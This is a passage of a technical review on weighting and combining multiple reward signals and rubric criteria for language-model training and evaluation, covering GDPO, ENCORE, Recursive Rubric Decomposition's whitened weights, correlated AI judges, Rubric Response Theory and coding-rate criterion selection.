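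ODIN's results are consistent with such a loss. Its accuracy rose by six percentage points where people preferred the shorter answer, but fell by more than four where they preferred the longer one. The preferences can't show how much of that drop came from missing real completeness, since the people who gave them may also have been impressed by length.

Little will be lost where quality and length are barely related. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlated at only 0.08 with answer length in characters, though that figure also pools different prompts. The legitimate correlation could be much higher for research reports or legal advice, which often need to cover many points.

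### Rewards that an agent can obtain separately

Independence can also mean that pursuing one reward doesn't bring in another. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, developed this idea for agents that play simple games. Their method divides the game's reward into components that always add up to the original, so it doesn't count any reward twice. It looks for the division with the highest value of

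J = Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢⱼ

Here Uᵢⱼ is the amount of component i that an agent collects, with later rewards discounted, when it does its best to collect component j. The first sum is large if agents can obtain every component, and the second is small if they rarely obtain one while pursuing another.

On a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, the method gave each of four components one corner. With two components, each covered half of the grid. Grimm and Singh also tried two to eight components on the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest. The method assigned nearly all of each reward to a single component, usually according to where on the screen the agent had earned it. Some runs failed because one component received all the reward, so they ran the method four times and kept the division with the highest J.

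Nobody has to name the components in advance, so they may not correspond to anything a person would want to weigh. The method also has to learn how best to pursue each component, and keep updating what it has learned as the division into components changes. That is feasible for a small game but would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

The definition could still be useful for checking a fixed list of attributes. A developer could train one model only for helpfulness and another only for correctness, then measure both attributes in each. If either kind of training improved both attributes about equally, scoring them separately would give the developer little control over the balance between them. Wang, Dong and colleagues did something close to half of this test when they trained a model on pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.60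 to 0.63. Two attributes that correlate because strong models do well on both could still improve separately in training.

### Noisy rules and unequal spreads

More recent methods for language models mostly keep the attributes fixed and change how training combines them. ENCORE gives less weight to rules whose scores are widely scattered. Li and colleagues chose ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people, and had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on each. For every rule they calculated the entropy H of its scores, which is zero if all answers get the same score and highest if every score is equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 across the datasets. The weight of rule k is therefore

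wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/2)

On RewardBench's safety tasks, this formula reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's. With a different starting model, the formula reached 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights.

ENCORE tries to reduce the influence of unreliable rules, not to correct for correlation between rules. Each rule's weight depends only on the distribution of its own scores, so two copies of a rule get the same weight. If one rule's scores have an entropy of 0.5 and another's have 1.5, the first rule gets 62% of the weight. With a second copy of the first rule, the two copies together get 77%.

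Entropy is also an imperfect sign of unreliability. A yes-or-no rule that passes every preferred answer and fails every rejected one has the highest possible entropy, because half the answers pass, but it is always right. A rule that every answer passes has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem about rules of maximal entropy, but the theorem assumes that such rules don't rate better answers higher. The pattern they found may hold for safety rules, where most answers pass and the few failures matter a lot, but it may not hold for attributes such as style or completeness.

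A second group of methods rescales each reward before adding. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training then uses each answer's advantage, its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) changes the order and calculates an advantage for each reward separately:

Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of reward k within the group. It then adds the advantages and rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

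GDPO is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for format and one for correctness. For one prompt, the better answer earns only the format point, so the totals are 0 and 1. For another, it earns both points, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives −1 and 1 for the first prompt but −2 and 2 for the second. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers GDPO, calls this loss of distinctions "reward collapse". In the GDPO paper's own experiments on using software tools, the format and correctness rewards both improved more with GDPO than with GRPO.

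Other researchers quickly adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to answer questions with a search engine.

GDPO equalises the rewards' spreads but doesn't remove their correlation. If two of three rewards were versions of the same test, that test would still count twice as much as the third reward. The final rescaling doesn't correct this, because it changes all three contributions by the same factor. In HelpSteer2, giving all three attributes the same spread would lower the combined share of helpfulness and correctness from 91% to 82%, but the two would still overlap. Equalising spreads also doesn't remove overlap from rewards made of many yes-or-no rubric items.

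Rescaling can also magnify noise. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally safe, their safety scores differ mainly because of scoring error, and dividing by the scores' very small standard deviation turns those errors into advantages as large as those from real differences in correctness. GRPO limits this problem because a reward that hardly varies has little influence on the total.

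## Generated rubrics that filter and down-weight overlap

Rescaling rewards leaves the overlap between them in place. Overlap is especially hard to control when a language model writes a new rubric for every prompt, because nobody reads thousands of rubrics to check whether two criteria measure the same thing. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about longer opening hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but it loses to a less informative answer whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

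Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, propose an automatic remedy called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It is designed to filter out overlapping criteria, then adjust the weights for any remaining correlation.

### Splitting and filtering

RRD works on one prompt at a time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers, and a language model reads all eight and proposes an initial list of yes-or-no criteria. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model propose two narrower ones. For an essay about monkeys, the initial list included a criterion requiring at least one factual detail. The final list had separate criteria for monkeys' agility, social structures, problem-solving and role in spreading seeds.

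Two filters then remove unsuitable criteria. The misalignment filter drops a criterion if it favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o, because such a criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues admit that this can fail where people prefer brevity or caution. In the redundancy filter, a language model rejects a new criterion if an existing one has the same intent or covers at least 70% of its meaning. A similar check rejects criteria that contradict existing ones. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

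On one benchmark, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds. This growth is surprising because splitting a criterion should produce narrower versions of it, and the redundancy filter counts narrower versions of an existing criterion as redundant. The filter evidently doesn't apply its instructions literally, because the published pseudocode keeps the broad criterion on the list when the model adds its parts, and a literal filter would then reject most of those parts.

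### The error bound

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong answer from a pair. They model the verdict of criterion k as

verdict = μₖY + Zₖ

Y is 1 if the first answer is really better and −1 if the second is. Zₖ is the criterion's error, and μₖ is its edge over guessing. A criterion that picks the better answer 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time has an edge of 0.2.

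The weighted sum of the verdicts therefore contains a signal of size w·μ, which points towards the better answer, and an error with variance wᵀΣw. Σ is the table of the errors' variances and covariances. The rubric picks the wrong answer only if the error cancels the signal. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the probability of this is at most

exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

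The fraction is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the bound falls as the fraction grows. Suppose two criteria have the same edge μ and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fraction is (2μ)²/2, or 2μ², twice what one criterion achieves alone. If their errors are identical, it is (2μ)²/4, or μ², so the second criterion adds nothing. It therefore helps to add criteria that point in the right direction, as long as they don't repeat existing ones.

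The bound is useful for comparing sets of weights, but it is too loose to predict a judge's accuracy. If three criteria are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is wrong 35% of the time, but the bound is 94%.

### Weights in whitened coordinates

The weights that maximise the fraction are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but estimating μ requires pairs for which someone has already marked the better answer. RRD avoids this by whitening the scores. It multiplies the vector of scores x by Σ^(−1/2), which produces new coordinates that are uncorrelated and equally spread, and then adds these coordinates with equal weights. This is the same as giving the original criteria the weights

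w = Σ^(−1/2)·1

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Shen and colleagues prove that these weights are the safest choice against the worst case, provided that no whitened coordinate has a negative edge and nothing indicates which one is the most informative.

Organisation and flow, which correlate at 0.8, each get a weight of 0.75, and accuracy, which correlates with neither, gets a weight of 1. The 0.75 is 1/√1.8, because the correlation makes the variance of the pair's sum 1.8 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The pair's share of the total score's variance falls from 78% under equal weights to 67%.

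The pair's share of the variance would be 67% at any other correlation too, because the whitened total has three uncorrelated parts with equal variance, and two of them always belong to the pair. If flow were an exact copy of organisation, the two would hold 67% of the variance, compared with 80% under equal weights and 50% with the copy deleted. (Σ has no inverse for exact copies, so this is the limit as the correlation approaches 1.) Under whitening, k copies of a criterion count √k times as much as one, instead of k times. RRD also needs the redundancy filter because whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

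Whitened weights are optimal only if each correlated criterion is more accurate on its own than the uncorrelated one. At a correlation of 0.8, organisation and flow would each need an edge 1.34 times that of the accuracy criterion. If all three have the same edge and the same error variance, the fraction in the bound is 1.96μ² for equal weights, 2.00μ² after deleting one of the correlated pair, 2.07μ² for whitened weights and 2.11μ² for the best possible weights. Whitening therefore gets most of the available improvement over equal weights here, and deleting one of the pair gets less of it.

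As a side effect, the formula gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary less. If two criteria are uncorrelated, and 95% of answers pass the first but only half pass the second, the first gets 2.3 times the weight. The formula can also produce negative weights, as in some of the country indices, although Shen and colleagues' definition of a rubric score doesn't allow them. Suppose four criteria are uncorrelated with one another and a fifth, which sums up the whole answer, correlates with each of them at 0.45. The four get weights of 1.33 each and the fifth gets −0.49.

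Estimating Σ is also difficult because each prompt has its own criteria. Eight answers can't give an invertible covariance matrix for 20 criteria, since its rank would be at most 7. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate with enough answers, but don't say how many they used.

### Where the gains come from

The main tests measure how often a model using a rubric picks the right answer from a pair. JudgeBench has questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Shen and colleagues used 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each wrote the criteria and judged the answers. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

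| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

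The largest gain is GPT-4o's rise from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, which is far too large to be chance. But 11.2 of those 17.7 points come from showing the model sample answers before it writes a rubric. Splitting and filtering add 3.2 points, and the whitened weights add 3.3.

The sample answers matter so much partly because half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, RRD reached only 57.4% with equal weights and 62.3% with whitened weights. On questions with a correct answer, a rubric based on a stronger model's answers can pass on some of that model's knowledge. The instructions for writing criteria encourage this to some extent. They forbid answering the question directly, but they recommend a criterion that names Ottawa as Canada's capital over one that only asks for the capital.

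In the other three columns, the rubric based on sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric. In those columns, splitting and filtering improved that rubric by 2.3 to 6.5 points, and whitening improved on equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points.

Whitening's 3.3-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to about 12 of the 350 pairs. It would be statistically significant only if the two sets of weights led to different verdicts on about 35 pairs or fewer. The 3.2-point gain from splitting and filtering is just as uncertain. PPE has almost 30 times as many pairs, so sampling error can't explain whitening's 2.5-point gain there. Whitening's 1.1-point lead over weights from a language model is probably real on PPE too, but its 0.9-point lead on JudgeBench could easily be chance.

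Shen and colleagues also tried stopping after 5, 10 or 20 rejections instead of their chosen 15. Whitened weights beat equal weights by 2.8 to 6.8 points across the four settings, with the largest lead at 20. This fits their explanation that longer lists contain more correlated criteria. But all four comparisons use the same 350 pairs, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The setting of 15 also gave the best JudgeBench result for all three kinds of weights, so the published scores may be slightly inflated.

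Ties are another possible reason for the gain. With equal weights, two answers tie whenever they satisfy the same number of criteria, but whitened weights rarely produce ties. Shen and colleagues don't say how they scored ties. If they counted them as errors and 6.6% of pairs tied under equal weights, breaking those ties at random would have raised accuracy by 3.3 points, as much as whitening did. Counting ties as errors might also help explain why the worst rubrics did worse than chance on JudgeBench.

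### Tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving half credit for ties. They also changed only the weights, not the criteria or the pass-or-fail verdicts. Whitened weights beat equal weights on all six of their benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points (1.7 on average). On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.2%, about a third of the gain Shen and colleagues reported.

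This is good evidence that whitening helps a little, but weaker evidence that it helps by correcting for correlation, because other unequal weights did about as well. Two of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested use a language model to sort the criteria into a few levels of importance, and each gained about 1.5 points on average.

Yang and colleagues criticise whitening for ignoring how much each criterion matters. In their method, a language model judges which criterion in each pair is more important, seeing every pair in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get a fixed multiple, α, of the other's weight. Because the comparisons may contradict one another, the method uses the main eigenvector of the table of ratios as a compromise to set the final weights. This method beat equal weights by 2.6 points on average, but Yang and colleagues chose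 α and one other setting separately for each benchmark, which favours it.

Their method also deals with overlap by instructing the model to treat a duplicate, or a criterion that merely restates the whole task, as less important than a specific and unique requirement. Some of its advantage over whitening could therefore come from recognising overlap by meaning. The method needs 380 comparisons for a list of 20 criteria, but only once per prompt, however many answers the judge then scores.

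A second test found no consistent benefit. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, applied whitened weights to fixed criteria and verdicts. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and rose by 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 405B. However, whitening had to improve on a baseline that already weighted the criteria by importance rather than equally. Experts had also written the criteria as separate, single requirements, which probably left less overlap to correct.

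Qian and colleagues also tested whether splitting broad criteria step by step matches more of the experts' criteria than repeatedly asking the model for a new list. With the same number of requests, their splitting method matched 57.4% and repeated lists matched 56.8%. With a second judge, the figures were 43.9% and 41.1%. These differences are small, so some of the benefit of recursive splitting may come from asking the model more often.

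Nobody appears to have repeated the whole RRD procedure independently. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, adapts RRD's prompts for writing and checking criteria but uses neither the splitting loop nor the weights.

### Training with the rubrics

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. With whitened RRD, the reward rose by about 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because each method appears to be measured on its own reward. A model that goes from satisfying 25% of a strict rubric to 65% raises its reward by 160%, while one that goes from 80% to 92% of an easy rubric raises it by only 15%, even though it may have improved just as much.

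Two outside benchmarks give a fairer comparison. BiGGen Bench covers general abilities, and HealthBench-Hard covers difficult medical conversations. The scores are percentages.

| Reward | Qwen, BiGGen | Llama, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench | Llama, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Rubric from the prompt and sample answers | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
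| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Whitening adds 1.5 to 2.5 points over equal weights. Splitting and filtering add about 2 points to the simpler rubric on BiGGen Bench but less than 1 on HealthBench-Hard. BiGGen Bench has only 765 tasks and HealthBench-Hard 1,000, and Shen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance could explain any one of these differences. Chance is less likely to explain why whitened weights beat equal weights in all four comparisons.

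Yang and colleagues found a similar result when they trained three Qwen models with fixed rubrics and evaluated each on five measures. Whitened weights did better than equal weights in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 1.3 points. Both exceptions were for the same model on Arena-Hard.

### Correlation that comes from quality

In the bound, Σ is the covariance of the criteria's errors, but measuring errors requires knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues therefore derive the weights from the covariance of the scores, so the formula doesn't distinguish criteria that repeat each other from criteria that both score good answers highly.

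Suppose three criteria make independent errors. Two pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the third does so 60% of the time. The verdicts of the two accurate criteria correlate at 0.64, because both are usually right, and each correlates at 0.16 with the poor one. Whitening gives the accurate criteria weights of 0.73 each and the poor one 0.90. The best weights would give each accurate criterion more than ten times as much as the poor one. With three criteria, both sets of weights produce the same verdicts, but on a longer list several poor criteria could outweigh the good ones.

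This problem may be common. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a single estimate of each answer's quality explains 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. That estimate comes from the same verdicts, so it would also reflect any bias that affects all the criteria. Even so, most of the dependence that whitening removes could come from real differences in quality.

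Shen and colleagues call the correlations an intrinsic property of the rubric, so they think unlabelled answers are enough to estimate them. But the correlations also depend on which answers are sampled, and including a few very weak answers would raise all the correlations.

The judge can also cause correlation. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reports that language models' scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning correlated above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for human raters' scores. The redundancy filter would keep both criteria because they are meant to measure different qualities. Whitening would reduce their combined weight, which makes sense if the judge is confusing them, because it then makes similar errors on both. RRD also has the judge check each criterion separately, a practice that roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's experiment.

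### Recognising overlap by meaning

The redundancy filter compares the content of the criteria rather than their scores, so it avoids the problem of shared quality. It works only if a language model can recognise overlap, and Shen and colleagues' published examples suggest that GPT-4o often couldn't. The final list for the monkey essay has 33 criteria. One covers how monkeys maintain biodiversity "through their interactions with other species", and another, in almost the same words, covers how they facilitate it. Two more cover monkeys in visual art, music and dance. In a rubric for a sales email, two consecutive criteria reward better search rankings.

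Overlap in the initial list can also remain in the final one. One prompt is a question about how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. Three of the six initial criteria check that the answer is 10, and the other three check that the response treats the apple eaten yesterday as irrelevant. All six stayed on the final list. The new criteria reward imaginative storytelling about the apples.

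*Rubricon* (2026) reports similar difficulties in using several language-model checks to find duplicates. Removing every criterion that any check flagged deleted distinct ones, while removing only those that all the checks flagged left duplicates behind. Neither approach consistently improved the rubrics. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for comparing pieces of code, uses a filter with nearly the same wording as RRD's, including the 70% rule.

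Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue against merging similar criteria. They have a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. If several viewpoints produce criteria for the same quality, they take that as a sign of its importance and remove only exact copies. When they had a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on RewardBench 2 and by 8 to 15 points on JudgeBench.

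These losses are large, but they don't show that overlap itself is useful. The same step also removed conflicting criteria, and the model may have discarded important requirements along with the repetition. A shorter list produces more ties, and RewardBench 2 counts a tie between a good and a bad answer as an error. The argument about agreement is weak too, because one model plays all five roles and its preferences probably influence every list.

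Even a filter that caught every duplicate would miss some of the overlap that splitting creates. The user asked for the sales email to be as short as possible. The initial list had seven criteria, one of which set a limit of 100 words. The final list had 30, and only one rewarded brevity. Most of the others rewarded adding something, such as an analogy, a case study, statistics or a description of the technical process. These criteria differ in meaning, but a longer email can satisfy more of them.

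With equal weights, brevity's stated weight falls from 14% to 3%. If the other 29 criteria correlated at 0.3 with one another and not at all with brevity, whitening would raise the 3% to about 10%.

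## Choosing how many criteria to keep from a large pool

A language model can write hundreds of criteria for a single task, far more than anyone would want to score. Shen and colleagues' lists grew to about 20, but that number depended partly on when they told the process to stop. The number worth keeping depends on what each criterion adds. An extra criterion can average out some of the judge's errors or cover something the rest of the list misses.

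### How much noise extra criteria remove

Suppose k equally weighted criteria measure the same quality equally well. The errors in their scores have the same variance and an average correlation of r. The variance of the error in the average score, as a multiple of the variance for one criterion, is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With independent errors it would be 1/k. The correlated set therefore averages out as much noise as

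k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent criteria would, and this is the effective number of criteria. If r is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, however long the list gets. At r = 0.5, five criteria do the work of 1.7 and 20 criteria do the work of 1.9. A thousand would still not do the work of two.

Unequal weights also lower the effective number of criteria. For independent errors, *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) defines this number as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. A rubric with one criterion worth five points and five worth one point each is therefore equivalent to about 3.3 equally weighted criteria.

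As with whitened weights, the correlation that matters is between errors, not between scores. Suppose the scores on 20 criteria correlate at 0.5. If the correlation comes entirely from real quality, the reliability formula from the writing test gives 0.95, so the average is nearly all signal. If it comes entirely from shared errors, averaging the 20 criteria removes only about as much noise as averaging two criteria with independent errors.

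Researchers have measured error correlations mainly for panels of AI judges, with judges in place of criteria in the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges correlated at 0.391 on average, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The equivalent number of independent judges was 2.6 for 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* (2026) and 3.5 for ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt for the same model helps less than adding a new model.

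*RoPoLL* (2026) uses 1/r to calculate limits of 2.0 and 1.4 judges from correlations of 0.49 and 0.71. But these seem to be correlations between the judges' scores. Excellent judges would also agree with one another, so the true limits are probably higher.

The closest figures for criteria are Sunkavalli's for Brazilian essays. If his residual halo is a fair estimate of the correlation between a judge's errors, five criteria were equivalent to 2.2 criteria with independent errors when the judge scored them in one reply, and to 3.0 when it scored them in separate calls. At the correlation for separate calls, 0.16, a list of 20 criteria would be equivalent to 5.0 independent ones, and doubling the list to 40 would add only 0.6.

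### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

The formula treats all criteria as equally informative, which they rarely are. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues use a model from educational testing to estimate how much each verdict reveals. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), treats the yes-or-no criteria in a rubric as signs of one underlying quality, like the questions in a maths test. The chance that an answer passes a criterion is

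P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the quality of the answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps adjusting the network to fit the latest verdicts. Its predicted difficulties correlate only moderately with the failure rates, at 0.38 to 0.48.

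RRT then looks for the quality that best explains all the verdicts on an answer. It picks the z with the highest value of

log P(verdict 1) + log P(verdict 2) + … − z²/2

The last term keeps the estimate near the average when there is little evidence. Suppose a rubric has an ordinary criterion with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2, both with a = 1. An answer that passes only the ordinary criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.43, and one that passes only the hard criterion gets 0.62. Counting passes would give both answers the same score.

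The same model can choose which criteria to judge. The information that a criterion provides about quality is

I(z) = a²φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the normal density and P is the chance of passing. For a = 1, the information peaks at 0.64 when the answer has an even chance of passing, and drops to 0.13 when the criterion is two units too easy or too hard. RRT adds up the information over a group of eight answers to the same prompt, has the judge score the most informative criterion, updates its quality estimates and chooses again. There is plenty to skip. Depending on the model and dataset, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

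All of this assumes that the verdicts are independent once quality is fixed. Two criteria may correlate because good answers pass both, but among answers of equal quality, passing one must not make passing the other more or less likely. An exact copy of a criterion violates this assumption. It has the same difficulty and discrimination as the original, so RRT treats it as equally informative and counts its verdict as new evidence. RRT can therefore double count, much as a plain sum does. In the example, copying the ordinary criterion changes the two answers' estimates from 0.43 and 0.62 to 0.67 and 0.24, reversing their order.

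Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that the information from duplicate criteria can't simply be added together. Using 48 answers per prompt, they tested whether pairs of criteria were still correlated after accounting for quality. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, between 14% and 24% were, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. Pairs with the least similar wording stayed close to the chance rate, so the remaining correlation appears where one would expect criteria to overlap in meaning.

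### Better scores from fewer verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on four sets of prompts, using either RRT or the usual weighted share of criteria passed as the reward. The trained model satisfied an average of 75.1% of criteria with RRT and 73.4% with the usual reward. For the medical and science prompts, they sorted the criteria in each set into four bands by how often the model had failed them before training. RRT did better by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including all the medium, hard and very hard ones. This makes sense because RRT gives more credit for passing a criterion that most answers fail.

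The overall gain is less certain because it was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and each condition had only one training run. The results also count every criterion in the test rubrics separately, so a model that improved on three versions of one requirement would appear to have made three improvements.

The savings are clearer. With half the criteria, RRT needed 49% fewer judge requests on the medical and science prompts, and each training step took about a quarter less time. The trained models earned the following shares of the available rubric points.

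| Criteria judged | Usual reward | RRT, random choice | RRT, most informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.8% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 95% | | | 75.1% |
| 80% | | | 74.9% |
| 50% | 71.4% | 73.2% | 73.9% |

These runs used a version of RRT that did not update the network during training. Dropping a fifth of the criteria reduced RRT's advantage by almost nothing, but dropping half removed most of it. With a random half of the criteria, RRT still beat the usual reward by 1.8 points, and choosing the most informative half added only another 0.7. Most of the remaining benefit therefore came from how RRT scored the verdicts rather than which criteria it selected.

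### Covering distinct ground

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, shorten a list by comparing what the criteria mean. Their method, Auto-Rubric, produces one general rubric for all prompts. For each pair of answers with a known preference, a language model writes criteria to explain the preference, checks whether they lead a judge to the same preference, and revises them up to ten times if they don't. The method then combines the new criteria with those already kept and selects a varied subset.

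To measure variety, it turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For n criteria with embeddings in the columns of E, the coding rate is

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

If the embeddings all have length 1, EᵀE is the table of similarities between criteria. The determinant is largest when the embeddings are perpendicular to each other. The tolerance ε, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how finely the measure distinguishes meanings. At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises C the most.

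With natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion raises the rate by 0.29 if their similarity is zero and by 0.07 if it is 0.9, while adding an exact copy leaves it unchanged. If the set already contains two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate, so the method can stop when the gain from a new criterion becomes negative.

That happened after 60 preference pairs, and the process ended after 70 with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of principles governs human preferences. But the coding rate would level off even if every new criterion were unrelated to the others. For embeddings of length 1 and ε = 0.5, it can't exceed 2, and a sixtieth unrelated criterion would add only 0.001. A negative gain requires some repetition, but the size of the final set also depends on the chosen tolerance.

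A language model then rewrote the 60 criteria as five broad dimensions. The published rubric based on human preferences has four checks for each dimension, 20 in total. The judge reads the whole rubric and ranks the answers without adding up scores, so an overlapping check doesn't automatically get extra weight.

Xie and colleagues don't report how accuracy varies with the number of criteria, but some of their results give a rough idea. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B was right 75.6% of the time without a rubric and 82.3% with the final one. Choosing criteria at random instead of by coding rate gave 79.1%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on careful selection. A flat list without the five dimensions gave 81.1%. Grouping the criteria therefore didn't lower accuracy and may have raised it slightly, although it also changed the list's length.

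Going below five dimensions did more harm. Removing any one of the five lowered accuracy on held-out data by 3.7 to 7.1 points. If two dimensions had largely repeated each other, removing either should have lowered accuracy only slightly. This is better evidence that the dimensions are distinct than their wording alone, though it comes from a single set.

### Frequent criteria are not the same as complete coverage

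Variety is useful only if the criteria are also relevant. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compared generated criteria with experts' rubrics for four legal due diligence tasks, such as reviewing a supplier's contract. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 336 to 478 criteria per task without seeing the experts' lists, which had 58 to 73 criteria each. On average, the generated criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria.

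The researchers then ranked the criteria in each pool by how closely each one resembled its five nearest neighbours, assuming that a requirement the model keeps producing is probably important. This is almost the opposite of maximising the coding rate. For comparison, they also used the experts' list to pick criteria, each time taking the one that covered the most remaining requirements.

| Criteria kept | Coverage, ranked by repetition | Coverage, chosen with the experts' list |
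|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 66.2% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Thirty well-chosen criteria had better coverage than 200 chosen by repetition. Ranking by repetition did tend to place relevant criteria higher, but the top of the list contained many versions of the same requirements. This weakens the argument from Fu and colleagues that agreement between several lists shows what matters. Agreement may show that a requirement is relevant, but keeping five versions of it adds no more coverage than keeping one.

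When a language model removed near-copies by keeping one criterion from each group of similar ones, the remaining criteria scored worse than the unfiltered pool on a measure that combines coverage and relevance, because the model also discarded useful rare criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test the coding rate, which would avoid the repetition but could favour an irrelevant criterion just because nothing else in the pool resembles it.

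Generating more criteria with the same method raised coverage by at most 1.5 points, while searching the documents in a new way, such as going through every contractual obligation, raised it by 6 to 10 points. The exact figures are provisional because there were only four tasks and the same language model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched.

### Two meanings of redundant

RRT and the coding rate would shorten the same list differently. Suppose a rubric for answers about chest pain includes these two criteria:

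- Tells the reader to call an ambulance if the pain doesn't stop.
- Explains which tests the hospital will do.

The ambulance and test criteria mean different things, so the coding rate favours keeping both. If 99% of the current answers mention the ambulance and half explain the tests, RRT would rate the ambulance criterion about a ninth as informative (0.07 against 0.64 for a = 1) and probably leave it unjudged. Skipping it is sensible for ranking these answers, since nearly all of them would get the same verdict. But it would be a poor way to define a good answer, and the evaluation would not detect it if a later version of the model stopped mentioning the ambulance.

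If we replace the ambulance criterion with "describes the tests that doctors will carry out", the two remaining criteria check for almost the same thing, so the second adds little to the coding rate. But if half of the answers pass each criterion, RRT rates both as highly informative and is likely to choose both.

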